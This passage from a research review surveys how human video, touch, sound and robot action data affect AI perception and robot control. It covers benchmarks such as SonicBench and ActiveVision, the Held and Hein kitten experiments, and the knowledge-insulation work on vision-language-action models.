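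Actual success improved modestly. After training on a simulated humanoid's tasks, the vision-language-action model's success rate rose from 38.3% with 1% of the human data to 43.8% with all of it. The world-action model's rose from 39.6% to 45.4%. Each model had 240 attempts, so the gains amount to 13 and 14 more successes. Chance could explain either gain alone, though both models improved.

The world-action model's gains from more human data also depended on the video generator. The model improved when built on the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1, but struggled to improve with a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2. *Open-HumanWAM* used the smaller generator and reported large, steady gains. The studies differ in the amount of human data, the robots' hands and whether pretraining included robot data, and any of these could explain the conflicting results.

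EgoScale did find large gains on a robot hand with 22 joints. EgoStudy's full collection is only about as large as EgoScale's smallest set, 1,000 hours, with which the robot completed only about a third of the work. The two studies also described finger movements differently. EgoScale converted each human hand pose into joint angles for the robot's hand before training. When its model predicted fingertip poses instead, as EgoStudy's does, small errors often led to implausible finger positions and the hand lost its grip. Predicting only the wrist was even worse, and the robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. The limit that EgoStudy found may therefore come partly from its labels rather than from human video itself.

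### How much robot data to keep in the mix

A developer with large amounts of human video still has to decide how much robot data to add and when. After pretraining on 20,000 hours of human video, Zheng and colleagues added a middle stage in which people and robots did similar tasks at similar tables, filmed by matching cameras. This stage needed about 50 hours of human recordings and only four hours of robot recordings. For each new task, they then used one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations for each kind of object. The robot scored 0.88 on folding a shirt and 0.55 on unscrewing water bottles. Models that skipped either the pretraining or the middle stage failed.

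The other approach mixes human and robot data from the start. DexWild, an earlier system that learned from human and robot demonstrations together, did worse when the share of human data was too high. *Open-HumanWAM* reports results for this approach with a second model, which receives a picture of the desired result. The team tested it on a real robot, with ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, and gave it no demonstrations of those tasks. With 14,618 hours of robot data alone, the model succeeded in 20.0% of attempts. Adding 45,938 hours of human video raised this to 30.5%.

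At that point, human clips made up about 76% of the training samples. The team then retrained the model on the same data but drew half of every batch from the robot recordings.

| Training mix | Ten easy tasks | Ten hard tasks | All 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 32% | 8% | 20.0% |
| 76% human clips | 42% | 19% | 30.5% |
| 50% human clips | 31% | 27% | 29.0% |

The team emphasises the gain on hard tasks, such as stacking two bowls, which went from no successes in ten attempts to six. But the easy tasks lost slightly more than the hard ones gained, so the overall rate fell a little. For example, success at fully compressing a sponge dropped from 70% to 20%. With ten attempts per task, many of these changes could be chance. The results fit DexWild's warning only on the hard tasks, which more often require precise placement or both hands. On those tasks, the robot's own recordings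 seem to matter most.

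## Touch, force and sound: what a camera does not record

The hand-movement labels in HumanScale do not record how hard a person's fingers press. Cameras do not measure force, and some properties of objects can be detected only through the forces the objects exert. School-level mechanics is enough to work out what cannot be determined from a video.

### What a video of a sliding block leaves open

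Suppose someone pushes a block along a level table with a horizontal force $F$. The block has mass $m$, and friction resists with a force of $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.8 m/s². The acceleration is then

$$a = \frac{F}{m} - \mu g$$

When the hand lets go, $F$ is zero and $a = -\mu g$. If the video shows the block slowing by 2 m/s every second, $\mu$ is about 0.2. A camera can therefore measure friction if something in the picture gives the scale in metres.

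Video of a push cannot determine the block's mass. If the block sped up by 1 m/s every second during the push, then $F/m = 1 + 2 = 3$ newtons per kilogram. A push of 3 newtons on a 1 kg block fits the video, and so does a push of 30 newtons on a 10 kg block. More footage of the same push would not help. If a force sensor reads 6 newtons, the mass must be 2 kg.

On a slope with angle $\theta$, gravity moves the block, and both gravity and friction are proportional to mass:

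$$ma = mg\sin\theta - \mu mg\cos\theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$$

The mass cancels, so a light block and a heavy one with the same friction slide down identically.

Video often contains clues to an object's mass. A steel block looks heavier than a foam one, a person lifting a heavy box strains, and a collision with an object of known mass would reveal the mass of the other. But a closed carton looks the same full or empty. Gao and colleagues note that a small push can show how an object responds to force, which helps a robot that can measure the push.

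### PokeWorld: which sensors reveal which properties

In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in PokeWorld, a two-dimensional simulation in which a robot finger pushes a round object. The objects look identical but differ in mass, drag (how quickly they slow when nothing touches them) and stiffness (how hard they push back when pressed).

The researchers first trained a small network on labelled data to estimate each property from 16 time steps of sensor data. The table gives its scores for the periods when the finger was touching the object. A score of 1 means the estimates were exact, and 0 means they were no better than always guessing the average.

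| What the network received | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's path from the camera, and the finger's commanded force | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| The same, plus the finger's own movement and touch readings | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| The same, with the object's true path in place of the camera's | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The result in the first row depends on the commanded force as well as video, and that force supplies part of the missing $F$. Drag scored poorly because contact obscures it. When the object glided freely, the network recovered drag from the camera alone with a score of 0.99, just as the released block's motion reveals its friction.

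Tan and colleagues then trained world models by latent prediction, without the correct values, and used linear probes to test which properties the models had learned. Supplying touch readings alone did not help with stiffness. A model that received them but predicted only its own learned features scored −0.01. A model that received only pictures but also predicted future touch readings scored 0.43, and one that both received and predicted touch scored 0.50. Stiffness barely changes how the object moves, so learning it does little to improve a model's predictions unless the model has to predict the force of contact.

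The score of 0.43 also means the table understates what the camera recorded. The small network received only the object's path, but the world model received whole pictures, which also show the finger. The finger's movement against the object probably gives some clue to stiffness.

Images alone were not enough to recover force on real robots. The researchers repeated the test on RH20T, a dataset that includes readings from a force sensor at the robot's wrist, and probed the models for the current force on unfamiliar tasks. Models that received only images scored below zero, even when they were trained to predict force. A model that received force readings and was trained to predict them scored 0.88. One that received the readings but was not trained to predict them scored −0.16. The same kind of network scored 0.91 before any training, so training had made the force information in the input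 unreadable to the probe.

A probe can detect a property that the model uses incorrectly. In one version, a probe measured drag almost perfectly during glides, yet the model predicted longer glides for objects with more drag. These models had only about five million parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

### What touch adds to a robot's cameras

The same problem with mass appears in robot experiments. *TacO* (2026) compares several touch sensors on tasks where a robot picks up light and heavy objects, inserts a plug and turns an object around. With only cameras, the robot tended to close its gripper to an average width for every object. With touch, it learned separate widths for light and heavy ones. Every sensor also helped with the plug. Without touch, the robot put the plug in the wrong place, pressed lightly and let go. But one sensor made picking and placing worse than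 with vision alone.

Adding touch can help a great deal on one task and not at all on another. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), touch raised the success rate for inserting an object into a hole from 25% to 85%. The success rate for inserting an HDMI plug stayed at 3% to 4% with or without touch, so either the difficulty lay elsewhere or the sensor was not good enough.

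The same study trained a camera-only model to imitate one that had touch. Compared with ordinary camera-only training, this raised average success by 16 percentage points on four simulated tasks and by 22.5 points on four real ones. As in PokeWorld, touch during training seems to have helped the model use visual clues it would otherwise have missed. On the hole task, however, the camera-only model's success rate stayed at 25%. Either the camera images lacked the necessary information or the training failed to transfer the skill.

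Touch can also help by making up for a camera view that the robot's hand blocks. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) reports that, when the robot had no wrist camera, touch helped most on three contact-heavy tasks and less on placing objects. Adding a wrist camera narrowed the advantage of touch, so part of the gain came from making up for a missing viewpoint. But on all three contact-heavy tasks, the robot did better with touch and no wrist camera than with a wrist camera and no touch, and the difference was statistically significant on two. This suggests that touch also supplied information that an extra view could not. The study used one robot, one type of sensor and one training run per model.

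*ContactBench 1.0* (2026) gives the clearest account of why touch sometimes fails to help. Its sensor covered only the inside of the fingertips, so it registered nothing when the back of a finger hit the object hard, which happened often as the robot threaded a nut onto a screw. On one of the four tasks with touch data, both models with touch did worse than the camera-only models they were built on, largely because the touch models stopped too early.

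### Why touch data are scarce

Most of HumanNet's million hours are web video, which has no record of touch, so researchers have to collect touch data with special equipment, which limits what they can record. The ContactBench team could not collect touch demonstrations for two tasks because the sensor was too bulky and covered too little of the gripper. The data are also hard to combine because sensors measure different things, and in the wrist-camera study the baseline readings of the low-cost pads changed when the pads were replaced.

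Some researchers therefore try to make up for the shortage of touch data by generating it from vision. Tan and colleagues cite one such project, TacGen, from 2026. The block example suggests a limit. A generator can learn that a sponge gives way and a brick does not, because the two look different. For a closed carton, it can only supply the force typical of cartons that look like that. Such data could still help teach a robot what contact usually feels like.

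### How audio models compare with people

Sound is much easier to collect than touch because microphones are cheap and most video has a soundtrack. Audio-language models, which take in sound and text and answer in text, have therefore had a lot of audio to learn from. Tests of basic hearing show whether that was enough.

*SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 systems on 12 properties of sound, with questions such as whether a clip is longer than 2.4 seconds or which of two sounds is louder. Each question had two possible answers, and the differences were large enough for people to hear easily. The table gives some of the results.

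| Property | People | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 93% | 87% | 77% | 71% |
| Loudness | 87% | 75% | 63% | 52% |
| Duration | 92% | 77% | 68% | 49% |
| Tempo | 87% | 65% | 59% | 50% |
| Direction | 83% | 51% | 49% | 50% |
| All 12 properties | 91% | 72% | 67% | 59% |

Qwen3-Omni was the best system, and about half of the systems did little better than guessing. The human figures come from only three listeners, who heard each clip three times. The listeners were better at comparing two sounds than at judging one. For pitch, they scored 100% on comparisons and 87% on single sounds, while Qwen3-Omni scored 83% on comparisons and 90% on single sounds.

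Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *VocalGrad*, tested whether models can tell how a sound changes. They took recordings of people reading sentences, raised or lowered one property, such as pitch, over the course of each clip, and asked whether it had increased or decreased. People were correct 94.4% of the time. The best of five models, Kimi-Audio, scored 51.8%, and guessing would give 50%. Models did slightly better on plain tones than on speech, but none reached 70% on any property, so the words were not the main difficulty.

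Models were also poor at comparing pitches. *PitchBench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could tell which of two notes was higher, and the best was right 72.7% of the time. When the models had to rank several notes by pitch, the best score was 20%, compared with 88.3% for ordinary pitch-detection software. Other PitchBench tasks involve naming a note by ear, which most people cannot do, so low scores on those do not show a gap rooted in perception.

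*Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abbood, Fu and Collier, 2026) tested whether models could recognise tunes such as "Happy Birthday" at different speeds. In a 1991 study, people typically recognised these tunes when each note lasted between 160 and 1,280 milliseconds. No model recognised them reliably without first hearing labelled examples. With examples, seven of 21 models qualified for the main test, and most of them did best at speeds within the human range. But when the researchers sped up or slowed down the examples, the best speed shifted too, so the match with people came largely from the examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still about 80% accurate at 3.6 seconds per note, a speed at which most people no longer hear a tune.

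Models did badly on notes shorter than 160 milliseconds. Abbood and colleagues think this is because software often cuts sound into pieces of about that length before the model receives it, much as it cuts images into patches. Similarly, on PitchBench, Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus named 85.7% of one-second notes correctly but only 4.8% of 50-millisecond notes.

### Whether the models lose the sound or fail to use it

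Sun and colleagues trained small probes on the audio encoders of eight models and got results similar to those from probes on images. The probes were at least 60% accurate overall, while most of the full models were close to 50%. This is weaker evidence of a readout failure than in BlindTest, where probes were almost perfect. In the two Qwen Omni models, the full model matched or beat the probe.

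Ryu and Yanaka's probes were more accurate and found two kinds of failure. Volume, background noise and roughness could still be read almost perfectly from the language model's last layer, but the model answered at chance. Pitch and speaking speed could be read from the early layers but faded in later ones. Ryu and Yanaka suggest that a change in volume shows up within a short stretch of sound, while detecting a change in speaking speed requires comparing distant parts of the clip.

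They tested the distinction by fine-tuning Kimi-Audio on 12,000 clips for each property. Training only the final layer, which turns vectors into words, raised accuracy to 88.2% on volume and 98.6% on noise, but only to 57.0% on pitch. Training the whole language model raised pitch accuracy to 98.7%. Both results favour the readout explanation, though for pitch the fault lay in the language model's earlier layers.

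Results on PitchBench are a further sign of weak readout. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named 7.1% of a set of notes when it had to supply the answer, and 58.7% when it could choose from five options. Random guessing would get 20% right, so it explains only part of the difference.

### What training on audio has and has not fixed

All of these models had trained on audio, so access to sound was not enough to remove the gaps. What they were trained to do with it seems to matter more. In *RAIL* (2026), 18 of 26 models did better on hearing tasks where knowledge of language helps than on tasks that depend on the sound alone. This resembles an image encoder trained on captions, which loses what the captions leave out.

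Training can also produce a skill that works well only under familiar conditions. In PitchBench, Audio Flamingo Next correctly named 59.5% of notes that lasted four seconds, but only 19.0% of one-second notes and 28.6% of 15-second notes. Its training data included a collection of four-second single notes. Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus did much better across different lengths and named 91.6% of notes on the basic task, close to the 95.8% and 98.7% of two specialised programs. A general model can therefore learn to identify pitch accurately. Yet the same model correctly identified when a single note started or stopped only 13.1% of the time, compared with about 80% for the specialised programs.

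Transfer between skills is uneven. After Ryu and Yanaka trained Kimi-Audio on one property, it often improved on related ones but scored well below 50% on some others, meaning it had learned to give the opposite answer. *SpectCount* (2026) reports broader but smaller gains. After Audio Flamingo 3 was fine-tuned only on counting artificial sounds, its scores on general audio tests rose by about 1% to 6% in relative terms. Qwen2-Audio gained about 9% on two of those tests. As with the computer-screen training for vision, software generated all the training examples.

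## Active looking and robot training: whether perception needs action

A robot has to make contact with things to collect touch data. Sight works at a distance, but some psychologists have long argued that animals and people learn to see by moving. They most often cite the kitten experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963.

### The kitten carousel

Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked and pulled the other along, through a mechanism that gave both nearly the same views. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow step on one side and an apparent deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, but the carried ones showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that kittens need to move themselves to develop visual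 skills.

In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether being carried had simply made the kittens reluctant to move. Each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it was carried. It later passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second. A kitten that was generally reluctant to move would have performed the same with both eyes.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result, and in 1988 Walk and colleagues raised a better objection, suggesting that the carried kittens were paying less attention to their surroundings. They let some kittens watch toy cars race round a track and others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. The kittens that paid more attention could tell the deep side from the shallow one, although none had walked. These kittens were not entirely passive, though, since they could still choose where to look.

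Later studies also cast doubt on Held's experiments on adults. People who wore prisms that shifted their view learned to correct for the shift when they walked around, but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Several later studies found no such difference, and some found that people adapted without moving at all. By the late 1970s most researchers agreed that moving oneself helps people adapt to prisms but is not essential.

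The visual cliff tests how a kitten responds to a drop, as well as whether it sees one. A kitten might see the drop without having learned how to move its paws in response. The experiment is therefore closer to a robot learning to control its arm than to a model following a line in a drawing.

### Three claims about action

People who apply the kitten result to AI could be making one of three claims. The first, the strong form of the action explanation, is that a system must act to learn to see. The second is that a system must act while it sees, for example by moving its gaze or asking for another view, even if it learned from recordings. The third and most modest is that recordings of actions help robots act but do little for their sight. The toy car with two buttons already supports the first part of that claim.

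### ActiveVision, a test that requires repeated looking

The claim about acting while seeing is the easiest to test on existing models. Zhang and colleagues built the ActiveVision benchmark to test it, and described the benchmark in *An Exam for Active Observers* in July 2026. It has 17 tasks with five pictures each, or 85 items. In some tasks, the model must search the whole picture, for instance to count the separate fields in an aerial view. In others, it must follow something, such as a tangled rope, and list the labelled points along it. In the rest, it must compare details in different places, for instance to find every cloth patch with the same outline as a template.

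A program draws each puzzle with random positions, shapes and curves, then an image generator redraws it as a realistic scene. The randomness is meant to stop a model from describing the picture once in words and reasoning from the description. That could work for a red circle above a blue square, but no short description captures the course of a rope with dozens of bends.

In the main test, the models could not crop, zoom or run code. They received the picture and the question and reasoned in words at their highest setting. Zhang and colleagues also ran three of the models as coding agents, which could write and run programs and view the images those programs produced. The last column gives the agents' results on the five tasks that involve following a path or a chain.

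| | Without tools | As a coding agent | Path and chain items solved by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% | 1 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.2% | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.7% | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% | 10 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% | 3 of 25 |
| Three people | 96.1% | | |

The three people scored between 94.1% and 97.6% and took about 34 seconds per item. GPT-5.5 solved nine of the 85 items and none of the items in 11 of the 17 tasks. It solved two items when the researchers left out the picture, and also two when it had the picture but did no reasoning. Raising its reasoning effort from lowest to highest added seven correct answers and multiplied the cost nearly a hundredfold.

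The ranking of the models means little, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 are only six items apart. The July results also predate GPT-6 Astra, which traced lines well in HumanSightBench, so the newest models may score higher on ActiveVision than those in the table.

### Whether the models failed because they did not look again

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models lack robust active observation. Their results show that models fail at tasks where people look repeatedly, but the models could fail for other reasons.

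In 18 runs without tools, no model listed a whole path correctly, and most went wrong at the first or second step. If a model read each step correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get the first two steps right 81% of the time ($0.9^2$) and a six-step path, the shortest in the test, right 53% of the time ($0.9^6$). The models did far worse than that from the start, so losing track late in a long path cannot be the main problem. Either they could not make out the path near its beginning, or they guessed the whole route without tracing it. Asking only for the first step would help distinguish these explanations.

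On two of the comparison tasks, GPT-5.5 at its three highest reasoning settings reported no difference on nearly every item and missed every real difference. These answers are equally ambiguous, because a model would answer this way if it never compared the two panels or if it compared them but could not resolve the details.

The coding agents could view images as often as they liked, and averaged 18 to 26 views per item. They improved most on comparison tasks, where a program can cut out a template and measure the match. On the path-tracing items, only Fable 5 solved more than three of 25, and all three agents failed every item that asked them to count tangled loops. Looking again was of little use when a model misread the image. In one maze, an agent's program treated a shaded hedge as a corridor and joined two openings that had no path between them. The agent viewed the program's output,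 which showed the mistake, and accepted it.

ActiveVision also does not compare views that a model chooses with equally sharp views it is given, so it cannot show whether models fail because they need to act or because they lose detail. In the computer-screen training, rewarding a model for well-placed crops improved its vision on other pictures, which is better evidence that active looking matters. That model learned where to look from software-generated screens, without a body.

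### How robot training can damage a vision-language model

A robot's training data contain actions and their consequences, which some claim a model needs in order to learn to see. Developers commonly build robot controllers by extending a pretrained vision-language model, so that the robot inherits the model's knowledge of objects and words. If acting teaches a model to see, the extended model should see better than the original.

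Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that extending a vision-language model to robot control can do harm. They work at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company whose model π0 has two parts. A pretrained vision-language model, the backbone, processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the backbone's vectors to produce arm movements, starting from noise much as a video generator does.

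The backbone starts with weights from long pretraining, but the action expert starts with random ones. When the two train together, the change to the backbone's weights $\theta_b$ depends on two errors:

$$\nabla_{\theta_b}\mathcal{L} = \nabla_{\theta_b}\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_b}\mathcal{L}_{\text{move}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}$ is the backbone's error in predicting tokens, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{move}}$ is the expert's error in predicting movements, and $\alpha$ sets how much the second error counts. $\nabla_{\theta_b}$ is the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction to each backbone weight. π0 was trained only on the movement error. Early in training, the expert's movements are poor mostly because its own weights are random, but the error changes the backbone's weights too.

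Driess and colleagues think these corrections interfere with the knowledge already in the backbone. In one of their examples, a robot controlled by π0 picked up a piece of trash when told to put a spoon in a bin.

Their remedy, knowledge insulation, removes the second term. The expert still receives the backbone's vectors, but the expert's errors no longer change the backbone. The backbone instead learns about robots by training to predict the same movements in the form of tokens, the way it predicts words, and it continues to train on captions and questions about pictures. When the robot is working, only the expert produces the movements, because generating one second of movement as tokens takes about 750 milliseconds.

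With insulation, robots followed instructions better, and π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to clear a table about as well. The advantage was less clear on tabletop tasks with the robot arm used for DROID, where the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09.

Freezing the backbone would protect its knowledge completely, but robots controlled by the frozen version scored as low as 0%. The pretrained backbone evidently lacked something that control requires. V-JEPA 2-AC, however, controlled a real arm with a frozen encoder trained only on passive video. Its tasks, such as picking up a cup, were simpler than the shirt folding and drawer opening that Driess and colleagues had their robots do. Still, its success shows that an encoder can learn to represent a scene well enough for some kinds of handling without acting in it.

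Driess and colleagues measured how well the robots worked and followed instructions. They did not test the backbone's vision before and after training, so their results can't show whether it improved or got worse.

### Visual test scores before and after robot training

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation*. They started from Qwen3.5-9B, an open vision-language model, and trained the whole model on 5,310 hours of recordings from robots and hand-held grippers. The resulting model, nanoAstra, writes its commands as text, such as one to move an arm five centimetres along one axis.

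To protect the model's other abilities, the researchers mixed in 1.55 million general examples, including questions about counting, locating objects and spatial layout. They tested the model throughout training. The table gives its scores at the start and the end, along with its success rate on RoboTwin 2.0's simulated tasks, none of which were in its training data.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
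| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 58.6% | 53.1% |
| ERQA (reasoning about scenes a robot might face) | 47.3% | 41.0% |
| CV-Bench, two-dimensional questions | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| CV-Bench, three-dimensional questions | 92.6% | 87.6% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 tasks completed | 3.2% | 17.8% |

The model became much better at controlling a robot and somewhat worse at answering questions about pictures. The largest fall was on ERQA, the test closest to a robot's work. The claim about learning to see predicts the opposite, but this is one training run with one way of writing commands. The researchers didn't train a copy on the general examples alone, so some of the loss could come from those examples or from further training of any kind. They expect that a broader set of questions would reduce the loss.

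The other comparisons gave similar results. In *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), a model trained on actions alone could no longer produce valid text. A copy that also trained on general questions stayed within 1.5 points of its original scores on five tests of pictures, text and charts, and it controlled the robot better when the scene changed. The combined training preserved the original scores, but there is no sign that robot data raised them.

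Further training on a narrow robot task may make a model lose basic knowledge. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, on a small set of pick-and-place recordings. The model's results did not improve consistently and fell noticeably on tasks that depended on an object's colour or state. The robot had to act on this knowledge in the test, so a drop could come from the model's vision or its control.

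There is better evidence that visual training helps robots act than that action training helps perception. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports clear gains in handling objects when developers mix captions and questions about pictures into the action training. Driess and colleagues found such data especially useful when the robot had to move objects it had not encountered in training. In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025), two robot models performed better with altered backgrounds after training that preserved their original visual features.

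### Robot recordings as questions, and Gemini Robotics-ER

Models can also train on robot data in the form of questions and answers. Robo2VLM, a dataset of 667,000 questions, draws on 176,000 recordings of real robots. In *VLM4VLA* (2026), training a small Qwen model on Robo2VLM improved its score on that dataset's own test by about 60%. Training on another set of questions about physical scenes raised its score on VSI-Bench, the test of room layout, by about 15%. So recordings of physical scenes can improve a model's answers to spatial questions like those it practised. But the model never acted, and the gain resembles that of Cambrian-S. The improvement in answers also had no clear benefit when the researchers turned such models into robot controllers.

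Google DeepMind, which released ERQA in 2025, also develops Gemini Robotics-ER, a line of Gemini models specialised for physical scenes (ER stands for embodied reasoning). The models answer in text, for instance with a plan or the point at which to grasp a mug, and other software moves the robot. This design rests on the idea that a model can learn embodied reasoning as question answering, separately from control. A high score for such a model would not show that robot experience had improved its visual perception, because specialisation changes the amount and kind of training at the same time.

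General models do well on these questions too. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, GPT-6 Astra scored 82.3 on embodied understanding, against 78.5 for the specialised reference model. Guo and colleagues note that OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether robot data contributed.

None of these studies isolates how acting affects perception, but Held and Hein's design could be adapted to do so. One copy of a model would control a simulated body and train on its own movement commands and the resulting video. A second copy would train on the same video without the commands, like the carried kitten. A third would train on both the video and the commands but control nothing, which would separate the benefit of choosing actions from the benefit of having a record of them. All three would take tests such as BlindTest and the rope puzzles in ActiveVision, where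 better control of an arm could not raise the score.
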